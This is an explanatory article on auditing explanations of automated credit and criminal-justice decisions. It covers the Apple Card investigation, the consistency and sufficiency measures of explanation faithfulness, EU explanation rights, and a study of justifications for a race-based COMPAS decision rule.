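# Auditing machine-learning decisions by comparing explanation systems across many cases

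## Explanations, justifications and what an auditor can see

Banks, insurers, courts and employers use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, whom to lend to, insure, release or hire. The people affected often have a legal right to reasons, and the organisation that made the decision usually writes those reasons itself. An audit of explanations is an outside check on whether the reasons describe how the model reached its decisions or only make the decisions look acceptable. It is rarely possible to tell from a single decision, because a person's file usually contains something that would support either outcome. The auditor can instead take many decisions, try several ways of explaining them, and compare how well each accounts for the whole set.

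### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state whose law treats most of what spouses acquire as common property. A customer service agent could not tell him why. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife. More complaints followed, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. It published the outcome in March 2021 in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*.

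The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies and interviewed applicants who had complained. It also obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints.

As part of its review, the department asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank could name the factors behind every decision: credit score, debts, income, the share of available credit already in use, missed payments and other items of credit history. The decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy, and none of the factors was unlawful. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared had different credit files. Sometimes only one of them was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card.

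Meanwhile, the department's statisticians tested the full set of applications for disparate impact, the legal term for a policy that is neutral on its face but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay fixed. They found no violation. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department also found no evidence of intentional discrimination.

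These exercises answer different questions. When a bank gives a lawful reason for one decision, the regulator learns that a lawful reason exists. It does not learn whether the bank treated other applicants with the same features in the same way. The two couples who started the affair are a good illustration of how loosely a file can bind a decision. Within days of the complaints the bank reviewed their files again and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. Files that had supported a low limit now supported a high one. (The department does not give the bank's grounds for the change; the publicity is an obvious candidate.)

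The regression covered every applicant, but it tested outcomes, not reasons. The department describes no check of whether the factors the bank cited to complainants were associated with the same decisions in other applicants' files. It had much of the material for such a check, since it had reasons for some applicants and outcomes for all of them. Combining the two is the basic idea of auditing explanations across many cases. The department also did not publish coefficients, margins of error or the size of gap it would have counted as a violation, so readers cannot tell how close the result came to one. Comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics also takes those characteristics as given, and the department warned that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders use them lawfully.

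The New York State Department of Financial Services was more critical about transparency. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant, so someone with a surprisingly low limit has no right to an explanation. The bank could explain every disputed decision when its regulator asked, but the complainants had not received those explanations. The department thought better communication could have spared them some confusion. It also criticised the rush to launch the card by a fixed date, and a rule that made account holders wait six months before they could appeal, which the bank dropped in November 2019.

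### Explanation and justification

A *decision system* is the model or rule that turns a person's data into an output such as "approve", "refuse" or "high risk". The *decision context* is the set of recorded facts on which the system decided a case, which for the Apple Card were the credit file and the application form. An *explanation* describes how the system reached an output. A *justification* is a reason someone gives to defend a decision, whether or not that reason affected the decision.

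"We refused you because you missed four payments" is both an explanation and a justification if the missed payments led to the refusal. If they did not, it is only a justification, though perhaps a reasonable one, since missed payments are a decent ground for refusing credit. It becomes a *manipulative justification* when the organisation chooses it to hide what the decision depended on, even if the applicant did miss four payments.

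Suppose a lender refuses every applicant who lives in a certain district and approves everyone else. Of its 1,000 applicants, 100 live there. The lender cannot admit to the rule, so its refusal letters cite whatever looks worst in each file. Sixty letters cite a short credit history, which those applicants do have, and none of the letters would look odd by itself. But 300 of the 1,000 applicants have short histories, and the lender approved 240 of them. It refused only one in five applicants with a short history, but everyone in the district. An auditor will miss this by reading the letters one by one, but can find it in an afternoon with a table of all 1,000 cases.

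An honest lender could produce a similar pattern, though. If its model refuses people with short credit histories only when they also have high debts, a letter that mentions only the history will give a reason that also fits many approved applicants. A poor fit between reasons and decisions is evidence that the reasons do not account for the decisions, but it is much weaker evidence of why, since the lender may be hiding something or may just have kept the letter short.

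### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have developed several techniques for explaining models that are too complicated to read directly. Most of the comparisons in the literature use one or more of these:

- Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the gap between this output and the average output among the inputs, with a rule that game theorists devised for sharing out joint winnings.
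- Anchors searches for a short if-then rule, for example "if income is low and there is a missed payment, refuse", that gives the model's output on nearly all the cases it covers, whatever their other features.
- A surrogate model is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that someone fits to imitate the complex one and shows in its place.
- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what change to a case would have changed its decision: "with 3,000 dollars less debt you would have got the card".

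In June 2020, during the investigation, Apple and Goldman Sachs began offering something close to a counterfactual explanation. Their Path to Apple Card programme gives rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying on time and reducing card debt, and approves them for the card if they complete it. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000. Reasons in this form are unusually easy to check, by seeing whether people who complete the steps get the card.

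### Four levels of access

What an auditor can test depends on what the organisation hands over. It is convenient to distinguish four levels.

- Decisions only. The auditor has the contexts and outputs of many cases. This is enough for a regression like the one in New York, for fitting a surrogate model to the records, and for checking whether some suspected factor goes with refusal. It is not enough to assess the organisation's own reasons, since the auditor does not have them.
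- Decisions with explanations. The auditor can now count how often a stated reason goes with the stated outcome, as in the example of the lender. The records are silent on combinations that never came up. If no past applicant had both a long history and high debts, they contain nothing on how the system would treat one.
- The right to submit queries. The auditor can invent applicants, change one item at a time and see what comes back, so a claim such as "with less debt you would have got the card" becomes directly testable. LIME, Anchors and the general-purpose version of SHAP need at least this much, because they work by running altered cases. (An auditor without it can fit a model to the records and explain that one, at the risk of explaining the wrong model.) The organisation still controls the channel and could answer test queries with a better-behaved system than the one its customers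 face. Submitting some real past cases again and comparing the answers with the recorded decisions is a partial safeguard.
- The model itself. The auditor can run it in private as often as needed and can see whether, say, the applicant's district is among the inputs. Two problems remain: making sure that this is the model in actual use, and making sense of it, since the inside of a large model is a mass of numbers and not a list of reasons.

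New York's regulator was somewhere between these levels. It had decisions for the whole population, but the bank supplied reasons, at the regulator's request, only for people who complained. The regulator also looked at the bank's programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of the model. It does not report running any queries of its own.

### The audit, step by step

With these terms the whole procedure fits into six steps.

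1. Collect the decision contexts and outputs of many cases. Approvals matter as much as refusals. An auditor who collected only the invented lender's refusals would find that everyone with a "short credit history" letter had a short history and got a refusal, and would conclude that all was well. The organisation should not choose the sample either.

2. Assemble the candidate justification systems. A *justification system* is a procedure that assigns a justification to each decision. The official one goes on the list, followed by whichever ready-made techniques the level of access allows. The auditor then adds *rival justification systems* that follow up particular suspicions. For the lender, one rival would give "lives in the district" as the reason for a refusal and "lives elsewhere" as the reason for an approval.

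3. Assign each case a justification under each system. The official system often has gaps at this point, because organisations seldom send reasons to people they approve, and the auditor has to restrict the comparison or work out what those reasons would have been. The rival systems have to follow a fixed procedure. An auditor who picks reasons case by case, with the outputs in view, can make almost any story fit, which is exactly the suspicion against the organisation.

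4. Score each system for *faithfulness*, that is, for how well its explanations match what the decision system does. Several measures exist. A simple one asks how often cases with the same explanation received the same decision.

5. Compare the scores with each other and with those of *control decision systems*, which are decision rules of known character, for example one that decides at random. A score means little without such controls. If a lender approves 90% of applicants by lottery, then any reason for approval, however silly, will go with approval about nine times in ten.

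6. Judge whether the official system falls so far short that manipulation is a reasonable conclusion.

The last step is easy in the invented example because the figure is 20% for the stated reason and 100% for the rival. If the figures were 80% and 85%, it would be hard to draw any conclusion, and there is no agreed threshold for cases in between.

A rival can also score well for bad reasons. If people in the district have more debt than people elsewhere, a lender that looks only at debt could refuse most of them, and the district would seem to explain refusals that were based on debt. Comparing applicants with similar debts inside and outside the district would help separate the effects of debt and district. A rival may also be too flexible. A system that gives each case its own reason can never be inconsistent, but it explains nothing. Testing the rivals on cases that the auditor set aside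 while building them is a reasonable precaution.

### What the law gives applicants and auditors

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For some years it was unclear how much an organisation had to reveal. The main authority on this is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 27 February 2025.

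This case resembles the lender example. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic, the agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard the dispute found that this information showed her to have very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

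An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check her explanation against other people's results. The court thought the right would be useless without some means of verification, since any organisation could hand out incorrect information.

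The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This wording requires an explanation in the strict sense, not just a plausible defence of the decision. A bare formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the score CK received differed from the one the operator acted on, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the score the operator used.

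The Court did not give CK a right to see other people's scores, which limits what an individual can check. If an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out national provisions, such as one in Austrian law, that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Comparing many cases is therefore legally possible, but a regulator or a judge is far better placed to do it than the person who was refused.

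The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the AI Act, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation decides on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article reaches further than the GDPR right in one respect, because the decision need not be fully automatic. But its wording is looser, since "main elements" leaves an organisation more room to choose what to explain than "actually applied" does.

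Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, even though the duties for high-risk systems were postponed shortly before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as those under EU safety legislation. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is outside that chapter, and the Omnibus does not amend it. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes August 2026 as the date when the remaining provisions that the Omnibus had not postponed began to apply.

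In practice, the right to an explanation in Article 86 probably has nothing to apply to yet. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. In a document from the negotiations, the Council of the EU considered the effect on Article 86 and reasoned that Article 6 does not apply while Section 1 does not. If no system is legally high-risk, nobody can ask for an explanation of a decision based on one. The more natural reading is that the right becomes usable on 2 December 2027, though an applicant could try to argue that it already covers systems listed in Annex III.

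Even then it may not cover older systems. The Omnibus keeps a rule that the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, the rule would let a private lender stay outside Article 86 indefinitely if it installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design.

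Public auditors have stronger powers than applicants do. The GDPR empowers data protection authorities to obtain from an organisation all the personal data and other information they need for their work, which can include records of thousands of decisions. Under the AI Act as amended by the Omnibus, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documentation on AI systems through the national market surveillance authority. Journalists and academic researchers have neither power, so they have to rely on public records, voluntary disclosure or the explanations that individuals share.

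## Scoring explanation systems: four explainers of a movie-review classifier

The invented lender refused everyone who got a "short credit history" letter, but only one in five of all applicants with short histories. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines these two rates as separate measures, consistency and sufficiency, and shows how many cases it takes to estimate them. The paper is about explanations of machine-learning classifiers, but the measures don't depend on whether the reasons are sincere, so an auditor can also apply them to official justifications.

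### Consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness

The decision system f turns a case x into an output f(x), for example "refuse". An explainer e is any procedure that assigns an explanation e(x) to each case, for example "has debts". The probabilities below also depend on how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

For *consistency*, take a case x and draw another case x′ at random from all those with the same explanation. The local consistency at x is the chance that their outputs agree:

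mᶜ(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ]

Global consistency, mᶜ, is the average of mᶜ(x) over all cases. It is also the success rate of someone who knows only a case's explanation and guesses its output by copying the output of a random case with the same explanation. With two possible outputs, global consistency cannot be lower than 0.5. If the classifier gives one output to a share p of the cases with some explanation, two random cases from that group have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest, at 0.5, when p is one half.

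For *sufficiency*, draw x′ from all the cases to which the explanation of x applies, including those that received a different explanation:

mˢ(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ ]

Global sufficiency, mˢ, is again the average over all cases. The lender's "short credit history" letters have a local consistency of 1 and a local sufficiency of 60/300, or 0.2.

Measuring sufficiency requires a way to check whether an explanation applies to a case. This is easy for "has debts" or for an if-then rule from Anchors. It is unclear how to do this for LIME and SHAP, because they produce a list of numbers about one applicant with no indication of which other applicants it covers. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess LIME and SHAP only for consistency.

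*Uniqueness* is the share of cases whose explanation no other case received:

U = (number of cases xᵢ with e(xⱼ) ≠ e(xᵢ) for every other case xⱼ) / n

where n is the number of cases. It does not measure faithfulness. It is a warning about how many explanations the auditor saw only once and so could not test.

### Ten loan applications

Suppose a lender decides ten cases and gives one of two reasons for each.

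| Cases | Decision | Reason given | Cases to which the reason applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Refused | Has debts | 1 to 6 |
| 5 to 10 | Approved | Has a stable job | 4 to 10 |

The lender refused all four cases with the reason "has debts" and approved all six with the reason "has a stable job". Every case therefore has a local consistency of 1, and global consistency is also 1. Uniqueness is 0 because each reason appears in at least four cases.

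Sufficiency is lower because the reasons overlap. "Has debts" applies to six cases, of which the lender refused four, so cases 1 to 4 each score 4/6 = 0.667. "Has a stable job" applies to seven cases, of which it approved six, so cases 5 to 10 each score 6/7 = 0.857. The average is (4 × 0.667 + 6 × 0.857) / 10 = 0.78.

An auditor usually has a sample and not every case the system will ever decide. For samples, Dasgupta and colleagues propose this estimator:

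M̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(Nᵢ > 1) × (Sᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

For sufficiency, Nᵢ is the number of sampled cases to which the explanation of case i applies. For consistency, Nᵢ is the number of sampled cases that received the same explanation as case i. Sᵢ is the number of those cases with the same output as case i. The term 1(Nᵢ > 1) equals 1 if the explanation covers at least one other case in the sample and 0 otherwise.

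The estimator gives cases 1 to 4 a sufficiency of (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.6, and cases 5 to 10 a sufficiency of (6 − 1)/(7 − 1) = 0.833. The average sufficiency is (4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.833) / 10 = 0.74, and consistency stays at 1.0.

The two figures for sufficiency differ because the definition includes x among the cases from which it draws x′, and a case always agrees with itself. If these ten applications are the lender's whole business, including x is correct and 0.78 is the exact value. If they are a sample from many thousands, the chance of drawing the same person twice is negligible and counting the match would inflate the score, so the estimator leaves x out. The difference matters only in small groups. With 400 refusals among 600 cases, the two methods give 0.667 and 0.666.

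### The four explainers

Dasgupta and colleagues tried the measures on a classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. They had 10,433 documents and used 80% of them to train a linear model, which gives every word a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words in a review. It ignores word order. They used the remaining reviews to compare four explainers, each of which highlights part of the text:

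- Top Coefficient highlights the word with the largest coefficient, positive or negative. It needs access to the inside of the model.
- Anchors looks for words that nearly always go with the same output.
- First Word highlights whatever word comes first.
- All Words highlights the entire review.

The last two are controls, since nobody would expect them to be useful explanations. The scores are means over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

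| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The top three explainers are in the order one would hope for, but the zeros for All Words are misleading. The model's output depends only on the words in a review, so two reviews with exactly the same words must get the same output. All Words therefore has a consistency and a sufficiency of 1. But no two reviews in the samples had exactly the same words, so every Nᵢ was 1 and the estimator gave every review a zero, even though the samples contained no evidence either way.

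The same problem lowers the score of First Word. There are only two outputs, so its true consistency must be at least 0.5, and the estimate of 0.37 is too low. An explainer that attached the remark "this is a movie review" to every text would score about 0.5 or more on both measures, because everyone would share the explanation. It would beat First Word and come close to Anchors on consistency. An auditor should include such a constant explanation among the controls, because the scores depend partly on how often explanations recur. (Top Coefficient probably does not owe its lead to this, since its uniqueness is higher than that of Anchors.)

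The uniqueness column also does not seem to match Dasgupta and colleagues' description of it as the fraction of test data with unique explanations. If half the reviews had a unique Top Coefficient explanation, each of them would contribute zero to consistency, which could then not exceed 0.50, but the table gives 0.69. Dasgupta and colleagues probably divided the number of distinct explanations by the number of reviews, which would be compatible with the numbers. Calculated that way, the uniqueness of the ten loan cases would be 0.2 instead of 0.

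### How many cases an estimate needs

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the estimator's mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth:

error ≤ 4/n + ( Σ p(π) × exp(−(n − 1) q(π)) )²

The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the share of cases that receive π and q(π) is the share to which π applies. When measuring consistency, the two shares are equal. The term 4/n bounds the random variation between samples. The part in brackets bounds the bias, which comes from explanations so rare that the sample contains no second case to compare.

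From this they derive a sufficient sample size. If K is the number of distinct explanations and ε the error the auditor will accept, it is enough to have

n ≥ K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

Suppose a lender uses 20 standard reasons and the auditor wants a typical error of 0.1, so ε is 0.01. Then n is 20 × 1,200 × 5.70, or about 137,000 cases.

The auditor needs far fewer cases than this. However common or rare the 20 reasons are, p × exp(−(n − 1)p) is at most 1/(2.7(n − 1)), so for consistency the part in brackets is at most K/(2.7(n − 1)). With 500 cases, the error limit is then 4/500 + (20/(2.7 × 499))², or about 0.008, so 500 cases are enough. In both calculations, the sample size depends on the number of distinct explanations, not on how complicated the decision system is.

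(The paper states the same error limit for sufficiency. The argument is weaker there, because a single case can fall under many explanations at once and change the estimate by more than the proof allows.)

An experiment with decision trees shows the bias in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues trained six trees, with between 64 and 2,048 leaves, on Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They used each tree as both the decision system and the explainer. The explanation for a person is the path of conditions to their leaf. Each person ends up in only one leaf, so an explanation applies to exactly the people who receive it. Consistency and sufficiency are therefore equal, and both are 1 by construction.

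A small sample gave an accurate estimate for the tree with 64 leaves, but the estimate for the tree with 2,048 leaves took about 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9. The calculation used above for 20 reasons gives about 8,000 cases for an error of that size, while the paper's formula gives 14 million. An auditor with only a few hundred cases would have given a perfectly faithful explainer a poor score. It is worth running a similar check before treating a low score as a sign of manipulation, using an explainer that is faithful by construction and has about as many distinct explanations as the official one.

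### Explainers that never repeat themselves

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that more data does not help if every explanation is different. Their proof uses two explainers of a system that gives one output for half of an infinite set of cases and the opposite output for the other half.

The faithful explainer gives each case its own explanation, which applies to no other case, so its consistency and sufficiency are 1. The unfaithful explainer pairs each case with one that has the opposite output and gives both the same explanation. Two cases drawn from such a pair have the same output only half the time, so consistency and sufficiency are 0.5, which is the lowest possible consistency with two outputs.

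Because the set of cases is infinite, the probability that a finite sample contains both members of a pair is zero. In either situation, the auditor sees a list of explanations without repeats. No estimation method can tell which explainer produced the list, because the observations are the same.

The difficulty remains in real populations, which are finite. If an insurer had ten million customers in five million such pairs, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing a complete pair.

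This matters for audits because explanations are easy to make unique. An organisation can put the exact debt, the date of the last missed payment and the length of the credit history in each letter, and no two letters will match, though every statement in them may be true. The auditor has to group the letters before scoring them, for example by treating "debts of 14,212 dollars" and "debts of 9,870 dollars" as the same reason.

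### Rounding and other settings

SHAP has this problem in an extreme form. Its contributions add up to the difference between a case's output and a constant, so two cases with exactly the same contributions must have the same output. This makes SHAP perfectly consistent in theory, a guarantee that LIME lacks. In an example from the paper, a system outputs 1 when two numbers have the same sign. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get opposite outputs, but for both, LIME gives the second number an importance of 0.44 and the first number none.

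SHAP contributions have many decimal places and almost never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues tried several ways of making them coarser on six datasets, with gradient boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees) as the decision system. Two of the datasets show how much the choice of method matters. The chess data has 17 possible outputs, so its scores are lower.

| Version of the SHAP explanation | Adult: consistency | Adult: uniqueness | Chess: consistency | Chess: uniqueness |
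|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rounded down to two decimals | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rounded down to one decimal | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the sign of each value | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Only the ranking of the features | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Signs of the five largest values | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

On Adult, rounding to one decimal instead of two raises consistency from 0.11 to 0.95. The model and the SHAP values are the same in both rows. However, rounding removes the guarantee of perfect consistency, because two cases on either side of the boundary between outputs can end up with the same rounded values.

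Dasgupta and colleagues recommend trying different rounding methods to find the best one for the dataset. That is reasonable for research, but in an audit the organisation could choose a method that makes its reasons score well, and the auditor could choose one that makes them score badly. It would be safer to fix the method before anyone sees the scores, or to report the results for several methods.

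Anchors has a similar setting, the precision threshold, which is the minimum share of covered cases that must have the same output. In the paper's example, the model predicts that a 38-year-old farm worker earns no more than 50,000 dollars. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule for him applies to 7,438 people in the test data, of whom 7,049 get the same prediction, a local sufficiency of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule has more conditions and applies to only 1,690 people, and sufficiency rises to 0.98. The number of people who receive exactly his explanation falls from 2,364 to 53. Across the datasets, a higher threshold raised sufficiency and uniqueness but lowered estimated consistency.

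### The same explainers on two populations

Consistency and sufficiency are averages over cases, so they depend on which cases the decision system receives. The paper's example is an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which is reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues randomly divided the Adult test data into two populations with different incomes. People who earned no more than $50,000 had a 75% chance of going into population A, and people who earned more had a 25% chance. The rest formed population B. They then estimated the consistency of Anchors, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations on each population, using coarser versions of the last three so that fewer explanations were unique. Anchors had the highest consistency on population A, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest on population B, at 0.885. The standard deviations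 over five repetitions were 0.003 and 0.006, so noise from a single run doesn't alone explain these gaps.

So it makes little sense to call one explainer more faithful than another without naming the population. A ranking from a public dataset may not hold for a bank's customers, and a ranking from last year's customers may not hold for this year's. The auditor should score all the candidate explainers on the cases the organisation decided. Repeating the comparison within groups, such as men and women, is also useful because an official explanation could do well on average but badly for one group.

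Scores from different populations are hard to compare even for a single explainer. Roughly three quarters of the people in Adult earn no more than 50,000 dollars, so about 90% of population A and 50% of population B do. If the model's predictions have similar proportions, giving everyone the same explanation would have a consistency of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on population A and 0.5 on population B. The winning score of 0.934 on population A would be only about 0.11 above that baseline, while the lower score of 0.885 on population B would be almost 0.39 above it. Any cut-off for suspicious scores would have to account for this.

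### Later uses and criticisms

In *DISCRET*, Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024) used consistency as their standard of faithfulness and built a model to satisfy it. The model estimates how much a treatment would help an individual. It writes a rule that describes the person, finds the people in its database who fit the rule and calculates the estimate from them. Two people with the same rule always get the same estimate, so consistency is perfect by design. Sufficiency is not perfect, because a person who fits someone else's rule may be given a different rule. Wu, Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that the model is slightly less accurate than the best models that give no explanations.

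Consistency alone is easy to game. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, describe an explainer that highlights a comma in every positive text and a full stop in every negative one. If every text contains both marks, neither indicates sentiment, but the explainer is perfectly consistent. A lender could do the same by writing "we considered your income" to everyone it approves and "we considered your credit history" to everyone it refuses. Measuring sufficiency would reveal the problem, because both statements are true of all applicants.

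A low sufficiency score can also result from the data rather than a flaw in the explainer. Weinbauer and colleagues show that for some kinds of data no explainer can reach 1. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" is negative. If an explanation applies to every text that contains the highlighted words, highlighting the entire review "great" is still insufficient. (All Words has a sufficiency of 1 only if its explanation means these words and no others.) In SST-2, another set of movie-review texts, 21% of the 66,973 entries appear inside an entry with the opposite label. That figure is probably higher than it would be for reviews in general, because the dataset includes sentence fragments along with the sentences they come from.

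They also derive a ceiling on local sufficiency. If a share c of all cases contains the whole of x, and a share m of those cases has the same output as x, no explainer can score above 1 − c(1 − m) at x. The ceiling is 0.86 for the worst entry in SST-2. An auditor can calculate the ceiling before attributing a low score to the explainer. This limit does not arise for credit files with a fixed set of fields, because no complete file is part of another.

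In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection. They argue that notions of faithfulness, including the one in Dasgupta and colleagues' paper, have loopholes, because an explanation can be correct and stable yet give no new information about the decision system. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of systems that could have produced the output. By this standard, SHAP and Anchors explanations of decision trees are uninformative unless one already knows that the tree is shallow. This is a strong result about single explanations, but it does not directly settle what an auditor can learn from thousands of them, since the definition considers one case at a time.

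A smaller problem is that sources use the measures' names differently. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, one metric called "consistency" checks whether an explainer gives the same explanation when run twice on the same case. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, includes both of Dasgupta and colleagues' measures, but its description on PyPI, the index of Python software, defines sufficiency as the extent to which similar explanations have the same label, which is closer to their definition of consistency. Anyone comparing published scores should check the formulas first.

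There are many other measures of faithfulness, and they can rank the same two explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common ones in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of the three have confusing names. "Sufficiency" in this other sense is how little the model's score drops when only the named features remain. "Comprehensiveness" is how much the score drops without them.

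Suppose a lender's refusal score is 0.8 for anyone with missed payments, large debts or both, plus 0.2 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three scores 1. Missed payments alone give a score of 0.8, but removing them changes nothing because the debts remain. A short history alone gives only 0.2, but removing it lowers the total to 0.8. A letter that names only the missed payments therefore does better on sufficiency, while one that names only the short history does better on comprehensiveness.

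Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by the setting, including the claim in the explanation and the disclosures the law requires. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender may not leave out a principal reason. The letter about missed payments leaves out the debts, which alone would have produced the same 0.8. Comprehensiveness detects this omission, but on its own it would rank the letter about the least important factor higher. A letter that names both the missed payments and the debts avoids the problem because it matches the better letter on sufficiency and scores higher than either on comprehensiveness.

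## Defending a racist decision rule: the recidivism experiment

Dasgupta and colleagues scored explainers that were not built to deceive. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, applied the same measures to a justification system built only to defend whatever a decision system decides. They paired it with several decision systems, including one that sorts defendants by race, and asked whether defendants or an outside auditor could detect the racist rule. The official justifications did not reveal it, even to an auditor who could see all of them. The clearest sign of the rule came from a rival justification system that could cite race.

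### The Broward County data

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

The public data come from the news organisation ProPublica, whose 2016 investigation of COMPAS for racial bias set off a long dispute with COMPAS's maker, Northpointe. ProPublica's reporters explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that they used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom it assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth with the county's criminal records up to April 2016 and counted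 a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

The resulting file on two-year outcomes covers 7,214 people. Zhou and Joachims removed ordinary traffic offences, cases without a score and cases with more than 30 days between the charge and the arrest. That left 6,172 people, the same number as in ProPublica's main analysis. In that analysis, 3,175 people were Black, 2,103 were white and 2,809 (45.5%) reoffended. Zhou and Joachims drew the statistics for the justifications from a reference set of 4,937 cases and used the other 1,235 as a test set of decisions to defend.

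Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the file wrongly includes 998 people whom the county assessed too late for a two-year follow-up. ProPublica kept them because they had reoffended, but dropped people assessed in the same months who had not. Without the 998, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Zhou and Joachims do not mention correcting this. The error probably matters little for comparing decision systems, since all of them are given the same cases, but anyone who checked a justification against the file would be using inflated reoffending rates.

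### What counts as an acceptable justification

Every justification in the experiment is a claim that people who share certain features with the defendant are significantly more or less likely to reoffend than arrested people in general. Zhou and Joachims set three requirements.

- It must be simple, so it can name at most two features, or three in a second run.
- It must be verifiable from past public records. The 95% confidence interval for the group's reoffending rate must not overlap with the interval for the whole reference set.
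- It must be relevant. The defendant has to have the features, and the statistic has to point the same way as the decision.

The justifications can use six features: three counts of juvenile offences (felonies, misdemeanours and others), the number of prior convictions, and the degree and description of the current charge. Zhou and Joachims left out age, sex and race because a justification that cited them would look unethical or illegal.

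The requirement of statistical significance is easier to meet than it sounds. If 45.5% of the reference set reoffended, the interval for the whole set runs from about 44% to 47%. A group of 200 people with 110 reoffenders passes because its interval, about 48% to 62%, lies above that range. A group of 100 with 55 reoffenders has the same rate but fails because its interval is wider, from 45% to 65%, and overlaps the range. Very small groups can pass if their rates are extreme enough. Five people who all reoffended would pass by this calculation, because their interval starts at 47.8%.

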